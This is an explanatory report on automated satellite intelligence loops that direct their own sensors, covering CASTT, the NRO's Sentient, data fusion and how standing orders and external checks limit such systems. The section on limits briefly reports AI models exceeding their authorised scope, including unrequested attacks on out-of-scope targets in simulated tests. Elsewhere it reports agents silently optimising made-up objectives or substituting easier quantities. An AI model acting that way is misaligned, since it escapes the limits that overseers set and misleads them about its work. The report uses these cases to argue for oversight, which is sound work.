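# Automated intelligence analysis that directs its own sensors: how the loop works and what oversight it needs

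## What a closed loop of analysis and collection is

Governments, companies and scientists use satellites, aircraft and radio receivers to observe places they cannot easily visit. A sensor covers only part of the world at a time, so somebody has to decide where to point it. For most of the history of satellite reconnaissance, people made that decision, based partly on earlier observations. Developers have since built software that analyses incoming data, identifies what is still unknown, and orders the observation that should fill the gap.

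In a closed loop, the results of analysis determine what the sensors collect next, and that collection feeds the next analysis, without a person intervening at each step. The term comes from control engineering, where the standard example is a thermostat. Its temperature reading turns the heater on or off, which changes the next reading.

The ordinary sequence starts with a requirement, a question that someone with authority wants answered, such as whether a particular warship is in port. A collection manager turns the requirement into tasking, an order for a sensor to observe a given place, at a given time, in a given way. The sensor collects the data. Processing turns the raw signal into a usable image, exploitation (analysis) extracts facts from the image, and dissemination delivers the report to whoever asked. US agencies abbreviate the steps from order to report as TCPED, for tasking,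 collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. The intelligence cycle is the wider process, which also includes setting requirements and the new questions that a report raises. This traditional process is already a loop, but people carry the work from one step to the next, which takes time.

*Closed-Loop Satellite Planning and Scheduling for Low-Latency Data Collection* (Dhingra, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the delay into four parts: from need to request, from request to collection, the collection itself, and from collection to delivery. Orbits and ground stations set a minimum for much of that delay, since a satellite in low orbit passes over a given port only at certain times. The first part is mostly office work. An analyst has to open the image, notice something odd, write a new request and wait while a collection manager weighs it against other requests. A ship making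 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so if the request is slow, the ship can easily have left the area by the time the satellite photographs it.

Large satellite fleets make the office work harder still. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US agency that builds and runs the country's spy satellites, launched over 200 of them in 24 to 30 months, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025). Operators had historically commanded each satellite separately. Chris Scolese, then the agency's director, wanted users to be able to ask in plain English how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait, and software to choose the sensors, angles and times and combine the results into one report. An NRO official said the agency's new constellation made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NRO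 says proliferated satellite architecture exceeding expectations, delivering enhanced intelligence capabilities*, which is about 1,100 a day.

If the software that reads an image also writes the next request, the time from need to request can shrink to seconds. People then make their main decision at the start, when they give the system a standing order that sets out its mission, places, sensors, limits and end date. In the manual process, a misread image produces a wrong line in a report, which a reader may catch before anyone acts on it. In a closed loop, the same misreading also directs a satellite's next collection, and whatever the satellite finds becomes evidence for the next round.

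A tip is an alert that something at a place and time deserves a closer look, such as a radar detection of a ship that isn't broadcasting its position. A cue is the observation request made in response to a tip, such as an order for a sharper optical image of the same spot. Practitioners usually run the words together as "tipping and cueing", but the distinction is useful because the gap between tip and cue is a natural place for a person to approve or refuse the observation.

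A system has a human in the loop if it can't act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. The same software can often run either way. For example, a customer might insist on approving any expensive image but let routine repeats go through automatically.

Fusion means combining data from several sources into one estimate. For example, a radar detection, a photograph and a radio signal can be combined to judge which ship this is and where it is heading. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office* (2026), Scolese called verification of automated tasking "relatively easy", because staff can run tests and compare the outcomes. He thought fusion was much more difficult to test, since it often happens in real time. A closed loop joins the two, so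 tasking software that passes all its tests can still correctly carry out an order based on a bad estimate.

### One system from end to end

CASTT (Cloud-based Automated Satellite Tactical TCPED) is a commercial platform from Auria, a Colorado company that makes satellite-planning software. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded its development. Dhingra and colleagues, who work for Auria, describe it in enough detail to trace an order through the whole loop.

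CASTT keeps track of its work as a chain of "work items", each of which corresponds to a TCPED step and creates the next one when it finishes. The rules for creating them come from the mission that the user set up. The chain has eight steps:

1. A user configures a high-level mission, such as "search, detect, track", instead of ordering individual images.
2. CASTT turns the mission into tasking items, for example an order to search an area.
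3. CPAW, Auria's planning program, compares what the satellite operators can offer and chooses which collections to buy.
4. SpyMeSat, Auria's ordering service, places the orders. It connects to seven operators, among them Maxar, Planet and Capella.
5. The imagery arrives in cloud storage, which creates a processing item.
6. Recognition algorithms search the imagery for vehicles or ships, and their detections create exploitation items, such as an estimate of a vehicle's heading and speed.
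7. CASTT completes the exploitation and, depending on the mission and the results, issues follow-up orders. These go back to step 2 as new tasking.
8. CASTT sends users the data, the analysis and notice of any new tasking.

Step 7 closes the loop by issuing follow-up orders, which influence where the next satellite looks. Without them, CASTT would be a fast, automated version of the ordinary sequence.

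The analysis behind step 7 has two parts. Recognition software from another company, Chooch, detects ships and reports their class, location and size, with a confidence level. Auria's own "pattern of life" tool then compares those detections with where ships of interest usually lie, which it establishes by grouping past detections from many images. The paper describes choosing follow-ups by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty, but it reports that a simpler rule was in use at the time. If the ship is where the system expects it, CASTT orders the next image of the same place at the normal interval; otherwise, it orders an image of another place already on file as a probable location.

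Auria demonstrated this with real satellites and a real port, but withheld the port's name and the dates of the demonstration. The only manual step was configuring the mission, which was to monitor the port for one ship and search for the ship if it was absent. CASTT ordered an image and passed it to the recognition software, which did not detect the ship. The pattern-of-life tool flagged the absence as abnormal and ordered an image of another port associated with the ship. The second image showed the ship, and CASTT compared the detections there with that port's history.

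This is decent evidence that the components can work together. A commercial system can go from finding a ship missing to obtaining an image of another port without anyone at Auria handling the order. Its own steps take under five seconds, so most of the remaining delay is the wait for a satellite. The evidence about the system's judgement is much weaker. The software chose from places identified beforehand rather than inferring where a missing ship would go. A failure to detect a ship can also result from cloud or a recognition error, which is partly why Chooch supplies CASTT with error rates and cloud cover. The matching class and size in the second port make it likely, but not certain, that this was the same ship. Dhingra and colleagues report one successful run and don't report how often the loop searches for ships that never left.

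CASTT can also run with more supervision than the demonstration used. Its autonomy is configurable, so analysts can stay in or on the loop.

### What the Sentient papers state

The NRO had described a far more ambitious version of the same idea, called Sentient, years earlier. Most of the first-hand public information about it comes from a few heavily redacted papers that the agency released in 2019.

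The clearest description is a page of NRO talking points (2016), which presents Sentient as a research and development programme with four core functions. "Data ingest and processing" establishes what information is available about a situation. "Sense-making" determines what that information means and what else is needed. "Orchestrated collection" seeks the best coordinated set of observations to fill the gaps. The fourth function, a framework and human/machine interface, governs how people and the system interact. The loop closes between the second and third functions, where a gap in knowledge becomes an order for sensors.

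According to the same page, Sentient would turn the sequential TCPED process into "a learning and adaptive cycle". NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) describes the old process as linear and centred on tasking. The NRO wanted to start from the intelligence problem instead and draw on every kind of source ("multi-INT"). The programme's objectives included demonstrating automatic tasking and collection, cataloguing normal patterns and detecting anomalous behaviour. The white paper also lists "self-aware" among the system's intended qualities, a term that refers to data on which satellites and other assets are available and how well they are performing.

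In a campaign plan for Sentient, the NRO (2019) contrasted "activity-based" with "schedule-driven" collection. A satellite on a schedule might photograph a port every Tuesday regardless of what has happened there, while under the activity-based approach it photographs the port when there is a sign of activity. The NRO wanted to show other intelligence agencies that activity-based collection had significant advantages, and it warned of obstacles, so it evidently still had people to persuade. It also noted that Congress was asking how it was implementing Sentient in its collection management systems, which suggests that the programme had begun to move out of the laboratory but doesn't show how far.

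The papers promise analysts better work. According to the talking points, analysts would be involved throughout the cycle while tasking, collection and processing run at machine speed, and they would be free to reason about a situation instead of searching for and correlating data. A short programme description by the NRO (2019) promises much the same. NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), a more concrete overview for prospective users, offers training in developing "mission threads", which draw on the signs to look for and the sensors that might detect them, and in monitoring alerts and retrieving the imagery. It also mentions a visual interface that lets analysts understand the automated decisions.

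This looks a lot like CASTT on a larger scale: people specify in advance what matters, the machine runs, and people read the output. That comparison is an inference, however, and the released passages don't settle the most important point, which is whether a person approves each order to a satellite. The white paper's phrase "analyst-driven machine automation to enable autonomous tasking" fits a human in the loop about as well as a human on the loop.

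Press accounts have gone further than the documents. The journalist Sarah Scoles, writing in The Verge in 2019, called Sentient an "omnivorous analysis tool" that is, or aims to be, able to take in data of all sorts, anticipate the future and point satellites at the most interesting parts of it. The documents support much of this, since they describe many types of source, automated tasking and modelling of what adversaries might do next. But the list of inputs is not public, so the documents do not support the claim about "all sorts" of data, and they give no measure of how well the predictions work.

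*Highly Classified NRO System Captures*, an article about a later release of records on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files, reports that Sentient detected a small unidentified object over water on 6 May 2021. The article concludes that more than one sensor captured the object, but the NRO slide it quotes doesn't establish this. The slide mentions only a second image of the same area about 15 seconds later, which a single satellite could have taken.

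The same records show that Sentient was processing real imagery in 2021, though it was still described as R&D in an email from that June. According to the email, the programme had a model for finding such objects, but it would search for them only if an outside customer asked for it to be turned on.

The NRO has kept secret which sensors Sentient can command, how often it is wrong and what approvals its orders need. It is also unclear whether the agency still uses the system, under that name or another. In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, Scolese (2026) said that the NRO was fielding a framework of AI agents to coordinate actions across its systems. "Collection agents" would help to monitor key information gaps and drive collection against urgent military priorities. These tasks closely resemble Sentient's second and third functions, but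 Scolese did not mention Sentient. The new framework could be a successor, a renamed part of the old programme or a separate effort.

### Directing a sensor and directing a weapon

The loop controls where a sensor looks. A bad cue directly causes a wasted image and a missed chance to observe something else. Neither the CASTT paper nor the released Sentient papers describe a system that fires weapons. Directing a weapon is a separate act with different legal rules, and a mistake there can kill people.

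The output of the first can still feed the second. The Sentient overview lists support to tactical operations among the programme's features. *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* (Machi, 2026) reports the agency's statement that its new constellation supports space-based sensing and targeting. GMTI, or ground moving target indication, is the detection and tracking of moving vehicles. The NRO (2025) lists the opportunity for combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, to task satellites directly as one of the constellation's benefits. Systems such as Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for finding potential targets in sensor data, are on the receiving side.

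Military forces can use the loop's output to protect troops as well as to strike. In his speech, Scolese recalled Red Dot, an NRO programme that combined signals and satellite imagery after the September 2001 attacks to locate probable roadside bombs. Troops who received the alerts could avoid the area and call in disposal teams. Another unit could use an equally precise position to aim a missile. The collection and fusion might be identical in both cases. The difference is a decision made outside the loop, by people or other software, to treat the reported position as a target.

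## Writing the standing order: what the system may look for, where and with which sensors

In the manual process, a collection manager who receives an odd request can phone the analyst and ask what it is for. A closed loop has nobody at that step, so whoever writes the standing order has to settle such questions beforehand. They usually start from a question too broad for software to act on, such as "Is anyone fishing illegally in the reserve?" A satellite can detect a hull of a certain length at a certain place and time, but not illegality, so a person has to decide which detections would count as an answer.

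Analysts use the term "indicator" for an observable sign that bears on a question. Ships report their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A fishing vessel that stops broadcasting is a weak indicator of illegal fishing, since transmitters also break. A radar detection inside the reserve with no matching AIS signal is stronger, and a photograph of the vessel with its nets out is stronger still. Each indicator needs a threshold, because a program can't act on "has gone quiet" until someone specifies how many hours without a signal that means.

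The order's other fields limit the search by specifying the area, the permitted sensors and their resolution, the priority relative to other orders, the budget, the expiry date, and the conditions under which the system must stop or ask a person.

Software uses the standing order to write smaller requests for individual satellites, rather than sending the order itself to a satellite. One order can produce dozens of requests, and each must stay within the order's limits. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (2025) describes a framework in which each request specifies a footprint on the ground, a sensor mode, a time and a particular satellite. The framework sends the request to the satellite's operator, then monitors whether the operator acknowledged it and whether the imaging succeeded.

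### An order for one silent trawler

Suppose a fisheries agency suspects that a trawler, T, enters a marine reserve with its AIS switched off. The agency could give the order below. The vessel, reserve and figures are invented, and the prices are placeholders.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Was T (38 m long) inside the reserve at any time while its AIS was off? |
| Tip | No AIS message from T for 6 hours, and a last known position within 50 km of the reserve |
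| Indicators | Radar: a vessel 28–48 m long with no AIS position within 2 km and 10 minutes. Optical: a match to file photographs of T with confidence of at least 0.80 |
| Area | 2.00° to 2.63° S, 100.00° to 100.54° W: about 60 km by 70 km (4,200 km²), which is the reserve plus a 10 km margin |
| Sensors | Radar at 5 m resolution or finer, over the whole area. Optical at 0.3–0.5 m, over at most 400 km² around a radar detection and within 1 hour of it. No other sensors |
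| Priority | 3 on a scale from 1 (highest) to 5; may not displace orders at 1 or 2 |
| Budget | $20,000: at most 8 radar images at $1,000 and 3 optical images at $4,000 |
| Period | 00:00 UTC on 1 November 2026 to 00:00 UTC on 15 November 2026 (14 days) |
| Stop | After 2 confirmed sightings inside the reserve, or at the end of the budget or period. Pause once T's AIS has been back for 2 hours |
| Ask the duty officer | Before any optical image; if match confidence is 0.50–0.79; after 3 radar images in a row without a detection. No answer within 15 minutes counts as a refusal |

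Several of these entries depend on each other. The optical limit of 400 km² is a box 20 km on each side. A trawler moving at 5 knots covers about 9 km in an hour, so it would still be inside that box if the box were centred on the radar detection. If the photograph came two hours after the detection, the box would need about four times the area, and the image would cost $16,000 at the same price per square kilometre. The resolution depends on the software that analyses the image. SkyFi, which sells imagery from many satellite operators, states in its service documentation that its vessel detection needs optical imagery finer than 1 metre for reliable results.

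Under the last entry, the agency will miss some images because an officer was away from the desk for a quarter of an hour. But if silence counted as approval, the system could take the most expensive and detailed images without an officer's decision.

An empty field in a standing order can be dangerous if the software treats it as "anywhere" or "forever". *ISW-Agent* (2026) describes a sensible way to handle missing values in a system that finds internal solitary waves (large underwater waves that show up in radar images). The system converts a written request into a "task contract" with fields for the steps, the place and time, the sensor, the model settings and the output. If a required value is missing, the system keeps the values it has and prompts the user for the rest. It also checks with the user about ambiguous targets, conflicting information and values outside the permitted range,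 and it rejects unsupported requests.

### Fixed rules, configured missions and plain language

The agency could give its order in three ways. The first is fixed rules, where a programmer writes the conditions directly, for example "if T's AIS has been silent for 6 hours within 50 km of the reserve, order a radar image." The same input always produces the same order, so testers can check the rules one by one. But the rules cover only what the programmer foresaw. If T's crew broadcast a false position instead of going silent, this rule would not apply.

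A configured mission, such as the "search, detect, track" mission in CASTT, is more flexible. The user picks a mission type and fills in the fields, and the software can reject values outside the permitted range. The user still can't request a mission type that the developers didn't build.

With plain language, the user types a sentence and a language model fills in the fields. Scolese's example from September 2025, a request to count ships in the Taiwan Strait, takes this approach, but Breaking Defense presented it as a goal, not a working system. The following May, the NRO (2026) was still saying that AI "can" make tasking "conversational rather than complex", and it gave no test results.

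The example shows how much a short question leaves open. The user may or may not want to count fishing boats and ships in harbour. The strait has no obvious northern or southern edge. The count could refer to one moment or a whole day. A single image is unlikely to cover the whole strait, and Scolese pointed out that a region looks different on each pass and asked industry how to stitch the data together. If the software adds up several passes, it may count the same ship twice.

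A limited commercial version already exists. SkyFi (2026) announced in July that users of general AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, could order new satellite images and recurring orders in plain language. The assistant calls SkyFi's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside services. One tool turns a place name into a polygon, others predict satellite passes and cloud cover, and another checks an order and returns its exact price. These tools cover a good part of the trawler order. The customer or the assistant would have to supply the expiry date, the stopping conditions and the question.

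Larger systems divide the work among several AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and run other software. Airbus (2026) is developing a military framework with about 90 specialised agents. One selects relevant imagery and sensor data, and another directs drones or satellites to gather more.

Chinese researchers have published a test of a similar design, the Air Target Agent System. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, describes a language model that interprets the request and plans the work for a set of agents and specialised tools. When given a command to analyse a port, the system split it into ship detection, vessel classification, dock analysis and traffic prediction, and ran several of these tasks in parallel. The researchers reported that analysis time fell from 342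 to 198 seconds and the task success rate rose from 70% to 90%.

Despite the headline, the article describes a test of image analysis and doesn't mention the system ordering a new satellite image. When a recognition model failed because its processor was busy, the system switched to another model without asking anyone. This keeps the work going, but the second model may have a different error rate, so a standing order that relies on a confidence threshold should also list the models the threshold applies to.

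### How accurate language-model agents are

The closest evidence on plain-language orders comes from tests of two related jobs: analysing satellite data with software tools, and planning observations.

For the first job, *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects results on three benchmarks. EarthBench tests quantitative analysis of images and other satellite data, ThinkGeo tests multi-step reasoning about images, and TerraLogic tests long chains of geographical analysis. The table compares earlier agents running on GPT-4o with RSure-Agent running on GPT-5.5. RSure-Agent checks the output of its tools.

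| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier agent, GPT-4o | RSure-Agent, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 248 | 45.3% | 70.2% |
| ThinkGeo | 436 | 9.8% | 26.4% |
| TerraLogic | 545 | 25.7% | 33.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the newer model. When RSure-Agent ran on GPT-4o, it scored 55.2%, 14.1% and 26.1%. Newer models will probably score higher still, but an agent that gets two out of three TerraLogic tasks wrong is poorly suited to doing that kind of work unsupervised.

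The same paper traced how the agents went wrong, using 1,229 runs by the three benchmarks' own agents. In 23% to 41% of the tasks that relied on tool output, at least one output was wrong even though the tool had reported no error. For example, a tool that measured the area of small vehicles included a swimming pool. These mistakes reached the final answer in 82% to 93% of cases. RSure-Agent makes its tools return evidence, such as the outline of each object they counted, and checks it. This reduced the share of errors that reached the final answer, but it was still 70% to 76%.

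More detailed instructions made much less difference than the choice of model in a test by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *RS-Claw*, they ran their agent on 234 EarthBench questions, once with the agent planning its own steps and once with the steps spelled out. Spelling out the steps raised the score from 68.7% to 70.8% with GPT-5, but lowered it from 33.1% to 29.2% with Qwen3-32b, a much weaker model. *OpenEarth-Agent* (2026) notes that such benchmarks generally give agents a fixed set of tools, so the scores are a weak guide to what happens when the right tool is missing.

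Agents did better at planning. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five agent systems 35 space-planning problems of seven kinds, with two hours for each. A separate program checked every plan for timing, geometry and resources. Two systems produced valid plans for all 35 problems, and the weakest managed 23. On four of the seven kinds, the best agent scored higher than the specialised solvers used for comparison. But there were only five problems of each kind, so small differences don't mean much.

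### How interpretation fails

The simplest failure is an ambiguous area. "Near the reserve" could mean within 5 km or 100 km, and the name of a port could refer to the harbour or the whole city. Technical descriptions can be ambiguous too. Some of the failures Wang and colleagues recorded occurred because the documentation was unclear about which side of a satellite's path counted as positive.

The software may give no warning of such a mistake. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) translates operators' commands into manoeuvres for spacecraft that approach each other. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered the operator's intent almost perfectly, but smaller models did worse when the commands switched to a radio style that the developers hadn't used when writing the prompts. Some runs ended with a workable trajectory that didn't match the command, just as the system in the trawler example could return a clear image of the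 wrong patch of sea.

A system can also pursue an indicator for its own sake. AIS silence matters here only because it might mean that T is in the reserve. If the agency scored its system on how many silent vessels it found, the system could score well by photographing an anchorage full of vessels with broken transmitters, without finding out where T went.

*AstroAgentBench* includes stereo-imaging problems, in which an agent must take overlapping images of a place from different angles to produce a three-dimensional view. Kimi K2.6 submitted valid plans for every problem but scored 0.25 on average, against 96.05 for the best solver, because its individually valid images often didn't combine into a stereo product. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes optimised an objective it had made up.

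An agent may also replace the quantity in the question with an easier one without saying so. In an example from the RSure-Agent paper, another agent, Earth-Agent, was asked for the trend in annual mean land temperature in the Ganges Delta from 2015 to 2020. It used only the image from 1 January of each year and found warming of 0.58 degrees a year. Using all 161 images showed cooling of 1.45 degrees a year instead, though neither trend was statistically significant.

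Finally, the scope can grow with each follow-up. A trawler that can make 10 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 39,000 km² six hours after its last AIS message, more than nine times the permitted area. After 12 hours, the circle is about 155,000 km². An order to "find T" therefore justifies searching a larger area every hour. The system will also detect other silent vessels there, and each could prompt another image, then one of that vessel's home port. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, but the agency paid for an answer about one vessel and one reserve. In the CASTT demonstration, the follow-up stayed narrow because the software chose among ports already on file.

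### Limits that the model cannot change

Telling the model to stay within the permitted area may not be enough, because the instruction is only more text for the model to interpret and can fail in the ways just described. Models also overstep limits in other settings. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that this OpenAI model, with some safeguards switched off, completed unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, described a successor that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

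It's safer to put the limits in ordinary software between the model and the satellite operator. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) recommends three separate stages for satellite operations: the language model proposes actions, conventional programs check that they are physically possible, and flight software or ground staff give final authorisation. That authorisation depends on safety classifications that people set in advance, regardless of how safe the model rates an action.

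For the trawler, the checking program would check every request against the table above to confirm that the footprint lies inside the rectangle, the sensor and resolution are on the list, and the order is still in force. It would also need to keep running totals, because a request for a ninth $1,000 radar image looks the same as the first eight and would pass if each request were checked on its own. For an optical image, the program would look for the duty officer's approval in a place where the model can't write. It could also store a list of excluded zones where the law forbids observation, and log each refusal.

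SkyFi's service has some of these protections. It has separate permissions for reading data, managing saved areas and placing orders, so a customer could deny an AI assistant permission to place orders. Its server checks each image order again before charging and refuses any that fails. Human approval is less secure because it relies on the assistant. The documentation tells the assistant to show the customer the exact price, get clear agreement, and only then send the order with a setting marked "confirm". The assistant could send that setting after misreading the customer's reply, or without asking at all. SkyFi also offers an order form on which the customer clicks a button, which is better evidence that a person agreed.

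These checks don't catch a request that is within the limits but wrong, such as a radar image of an empty corner of the reserve. *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026), which concerns communication satellites, proposes catching such errors with software that turns the model's output back into plain language and compares it with the operator's request. If the priorities appear reversed, the model has to try again. A second check covers the physics and a third estimates the effect on performance. If any of the three fails, a person receives an alert with the model's reasoning. More simply, the agency could show the officer the completed table and a map before the order takes effect.

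The same officer should decide whether to widen the order later. If T leaves the rectangle, the loop can send the officer T's last position and a request for a larger area. It then waits until the officer issues a new order with its own budget and expiry date.

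## From incoming data to an estimate: fusing sources and raising alerts

The standing order defines what would count as an answer. The system keeps an estimate, which is a list of possible answers with a probability for each, and revises it as data arrive. Most of the data don't identify the ship. A radar image shows a bright spot of a certain length, and a radio receiver on a satellite records a transmission and roughly where it came from. AIS messages include an identity, but a silent ship sends none. The software therefore has to work out which ship each detection belongs to before it can revise the estimate.

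### Matching detections to one ship

Matching usually starts with a gate, a limit on distance and time beyond which the software won't treat two records as the same ship. The trawler order used 2 km and 10 minutes. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 4.6 km in 10 minutes, so software that compared a radar detection with the ship's last reported position could easily mark a ship that was broadcasting properly as silent. To avoid this, the software first has to project the AIS track to the time of the image.

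If several ships pass the gate, the software scores each one. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods for satellite radio detections, which are accurate to about 1 km at best. It considered only ships whose AIS track covered the time of the detection and passed within 6 km of it in the three hours before or after. The best method was a simple one that adds the distance as a fraction of 6 km to the time gap as a fraction of 3 hours, then picks the ship with the lowest total.

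Suppose ship X's track passes 1.2 km from the detection, 12 minutes before it, and ship Y's passes 0.6 km away, 90 minutes before it. X scores 1.2/6 + 0.2/3 = 0.27 and Y scores 0.6/6 + 1.5/3 = 0.60. The software picks X, although Y's track comes closer.

When there were at least two candidates, this score picked the right ship 90% of the time, compared with 63% for distance alone and 86% for the more elaborate statistical model that Grimm and colleagues had set out to test. Real radio data are commercial and not public, so the team simulated detections by adding random errors to the AIS positions of cargo ships off the US coast. Real receivers also miss ships and report false ones, so 90% is probably optimistic.

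It is harder to recognise that the right ship isn't among the candidates at all, which is the situation with a silent ship. To imitate this, Grimm and colleagues removed a fifth of the vessels from the AIS data. The gate correctly left 70% of those vessels' detections without a match. In the other 30% of cases, another ship was close enough to be a candidate, and only a poor score could reveal that it was the wrong one. Given one detection with a true match and one of these without, the score ranked them correctly 90% of the time. (Statisticians call this measure the AUC. Here it was 0.90, and random guessing would get 0.50.)

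*DarkVesselNet* (2026), a proposed method for finding silent ships, recommends reporting the two kinds of matching error separately. In a closed loop, a false match gives a silent ship another ship's identity, so the system stops looking for it. A missed match makes an honest ship look silent, and the system may then pay for an image of it.

Software can also match ships between two images without knowing their identities. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, ran such a program on the satellite CogniSAT-6. It scores every possible pair of ships by adding up the distance between them and their differences in length and width, each relative to a permitted maximum. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total score, giving each ship at most one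 partner. The program also discards pairs that don't fit the overall shift between the images.

The satellite treats ships it matches between the two images as stationary and, after the second image, sends down only the others. Castro Traba and colleagues report that both recall (the share of true matches found) and precision (the share of reported matches that were right) exceeded 0.8. But the program compares only size and position, so two similar tankers that swapped berths between the images would look like ships that hadn't moved.

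### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Once the software has matched a detection to a ship, or failed to find the ship where it looked, it can revise the estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard method. It multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the chance of getting this observation if that possibility were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

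For example, a ship's habits might suggest that it is at port A with probability 0.80, at B with 0.12, at C with 0.05 and elsewhere with 0.03. The detector reports a ship in 90% of images that contain one and in 5% of images that don't. The system orders one image of A, and the detector reports nothing. The probability of that result is 0.10 if the ship is at A and 0.95 if it is anywhere else.

| Ship is at | Before | Chance of an empty result | Product | After |
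|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0800 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.1140 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.18 |
| Elsewhere | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.0285 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.2700 | 1.00 (before rounding) |

B is now the most likely place, but a program that treated the empty image as proof that the ship had left A would be wrong three times in ten.

CASTT works similarly. According to Dhingra and colleagues, it uses the recognition software's error rates in Bayesian updates on whether a vehicle is present in each area it monitors. If the system in the example then ordered an image of B and the detector gave a positive result, the probability that the ship is at B would rise from 0.42 to 0.93.

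That result depends heavily on the 5% false-alarm rate. That rate may be right for an empty harbour, but if similar ships often use port B and the detector mistakes one of them for the ship in question 30% of the time, the probability only rises to 0.69. The error rate has to fit the question, and identifying a particular ship is harder than detecting that some ship is present.

Cloud changes the rates too. If it hides half of port A, the detection rate falls to about 45%, and the same empty result leaves the probability for port A at 0.70 instead of 0.30. If it hides the whole port, the image contains no information about the ship, and the probabilities should not change. A program that stores only "no ship detected" can't distinguish these cases.

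With several sources, it's easier to work in odds. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its chance if the ship is there, divided by its chance if it isn't. A detection has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a miss has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds on A were 4 to 1 before the image, and multiplying by 0.105 gives 0.42 to 1, which is 30% again. A radar image, a photograph and a radio signal each contribute a ratio, and the system multiplies the odds by each one. This is only valid if the sources' errors are independent.

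### Two reports with one origin

Suppose a second image of port A is also empty. If its errors are independent of the first image's, the probability that the ship is at A falls from 30% to 4%. But if the second image is the first one, sold by another supplier under a different file name, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 30%. Software that counts the image twice will almost rule out a port where the ship may well be.

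In practice, the overlap is often partial. Say half of the detector's misses have a lasting cause, such as a crane that hides the ship's berth, and the other half are chance. Two separate images, both empty, then leave A at 19%. The second image still adds information, but much less than the simple multiplication implies.

The same problem arises with radio signals. Grimm and colleagues point out that ships carry several transmitters, so one ship can produce several detections. A system that treats each detection as separate evidence will overestimate the probability that the ship is there, or may report several ships.

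Other overlaps are harder to spot because they come from the way a detector learned. Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, trained a ship detector on radar images of twelve busy US ports and used AIS to label which patches of each image contained a ship. For each ship they took the AIS report closest in time to the image, up to 20 minutes away, and moved the reported position to the nearest strong radar echo within 500 m. After that step, the two positions agree because the software made them agree. The agreement is no longer evidence that the report and the echo belong to the same ship. (For some of their other tests, they checked the matches by hand.)

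Patches without an AIS report counted as empty even if they contained a silent ship, a limitation that Vinge and colleagues acknowledge. If many silent ships are of a kind that rarely broadcasts, such as small fishing boats, the detector may learn to ignore that kind. A missing AIS signal and a missing radar detection would then partly have the same cause, so a system that treated them as independent evidence of an empty sea would be overconfident.

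To avoid double counting, the system has to store each item's provenance (which sensor recorded it, when, and how it was processed) and count items with the same origin only once. Provenance matters even more when the system's own earlier reports return as apparent news or when someone plants false signals, two problems discussed later.

### The age of the data

An observation describes the moment when the sensor made it. If an image shows the ship at port A, the probability that the ship is there at that moment is 99%. Suppose ships like this one have a 10% chance of leaving on any given day. After a week without new evidence, the probability is down to 47%, and the other 53% is spread across B, C and the open sea. The system has to make this adjustment before it applies Bayes' rule to the next image. It also has to measure an image's age from when the satellite took it, which may be many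 hours before the image arrived.

Data about ships under way go stale much faster. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, by Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, includes a test of forecasts of ship positions off the US East Coast. The forecasts come from TrAISformer, a neural network that they trained on about nine weeks of AIS tracks from the area. On data from later in March 2024, the error grew as follows:

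| Hours ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.48 | 2.82 | 4.83 | 6.59 | 6.78 | 7.16 |

The paper labels these figures as mean squared error in kilometres, which can't be quite right, since a squared distance would be in square kilometres. The typical error grows from about 1.5 km to 7.2 km if the figures are plain distances, or from about 1.2 km to 2.7 km if they are squared. Either way, a satellite that photographs a box 200 m on each side, as in the paper's experiment, could miss the ship even after one hour.

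The framework accounts for this by lowering the value of an observation as the tip ages. With the experiment's settings, the value falls by about 18% an hour and halves in three and a half hours.

### From an estimate to an alert

The framework also uses the same forecasts to decide when something is unusual enough to become a tip. It compares each ship's reported position with the one forecast from data up to an hour earlier, and raises a tip if they are more than 3.0 km apart. This rule produced four tips on 30 March 2024, the day of the experiment.

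The 3 km threshold only makes sense for the one-hour forecast. If the errors in the table are plain distances, a three-hour forecast is typically off by 4.8 km, so the same threshold would flag many ships that were behaving normally. The threshold has to increase with the age of the data behind the forecast.

Each tip gets a score between 0 and 1 that combines deviation, meaning how far the ship is from its forecast position, with urgency. If D is the forecast error in kilometres and L is the number of hours over which forecasts for that kind of ship in that area stay reliable, then:

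- deviation = 1 − 3.0/D
- urgency = 1/(1 + log(1 + L))
- score = α × deviation + (1 − α) × urgency

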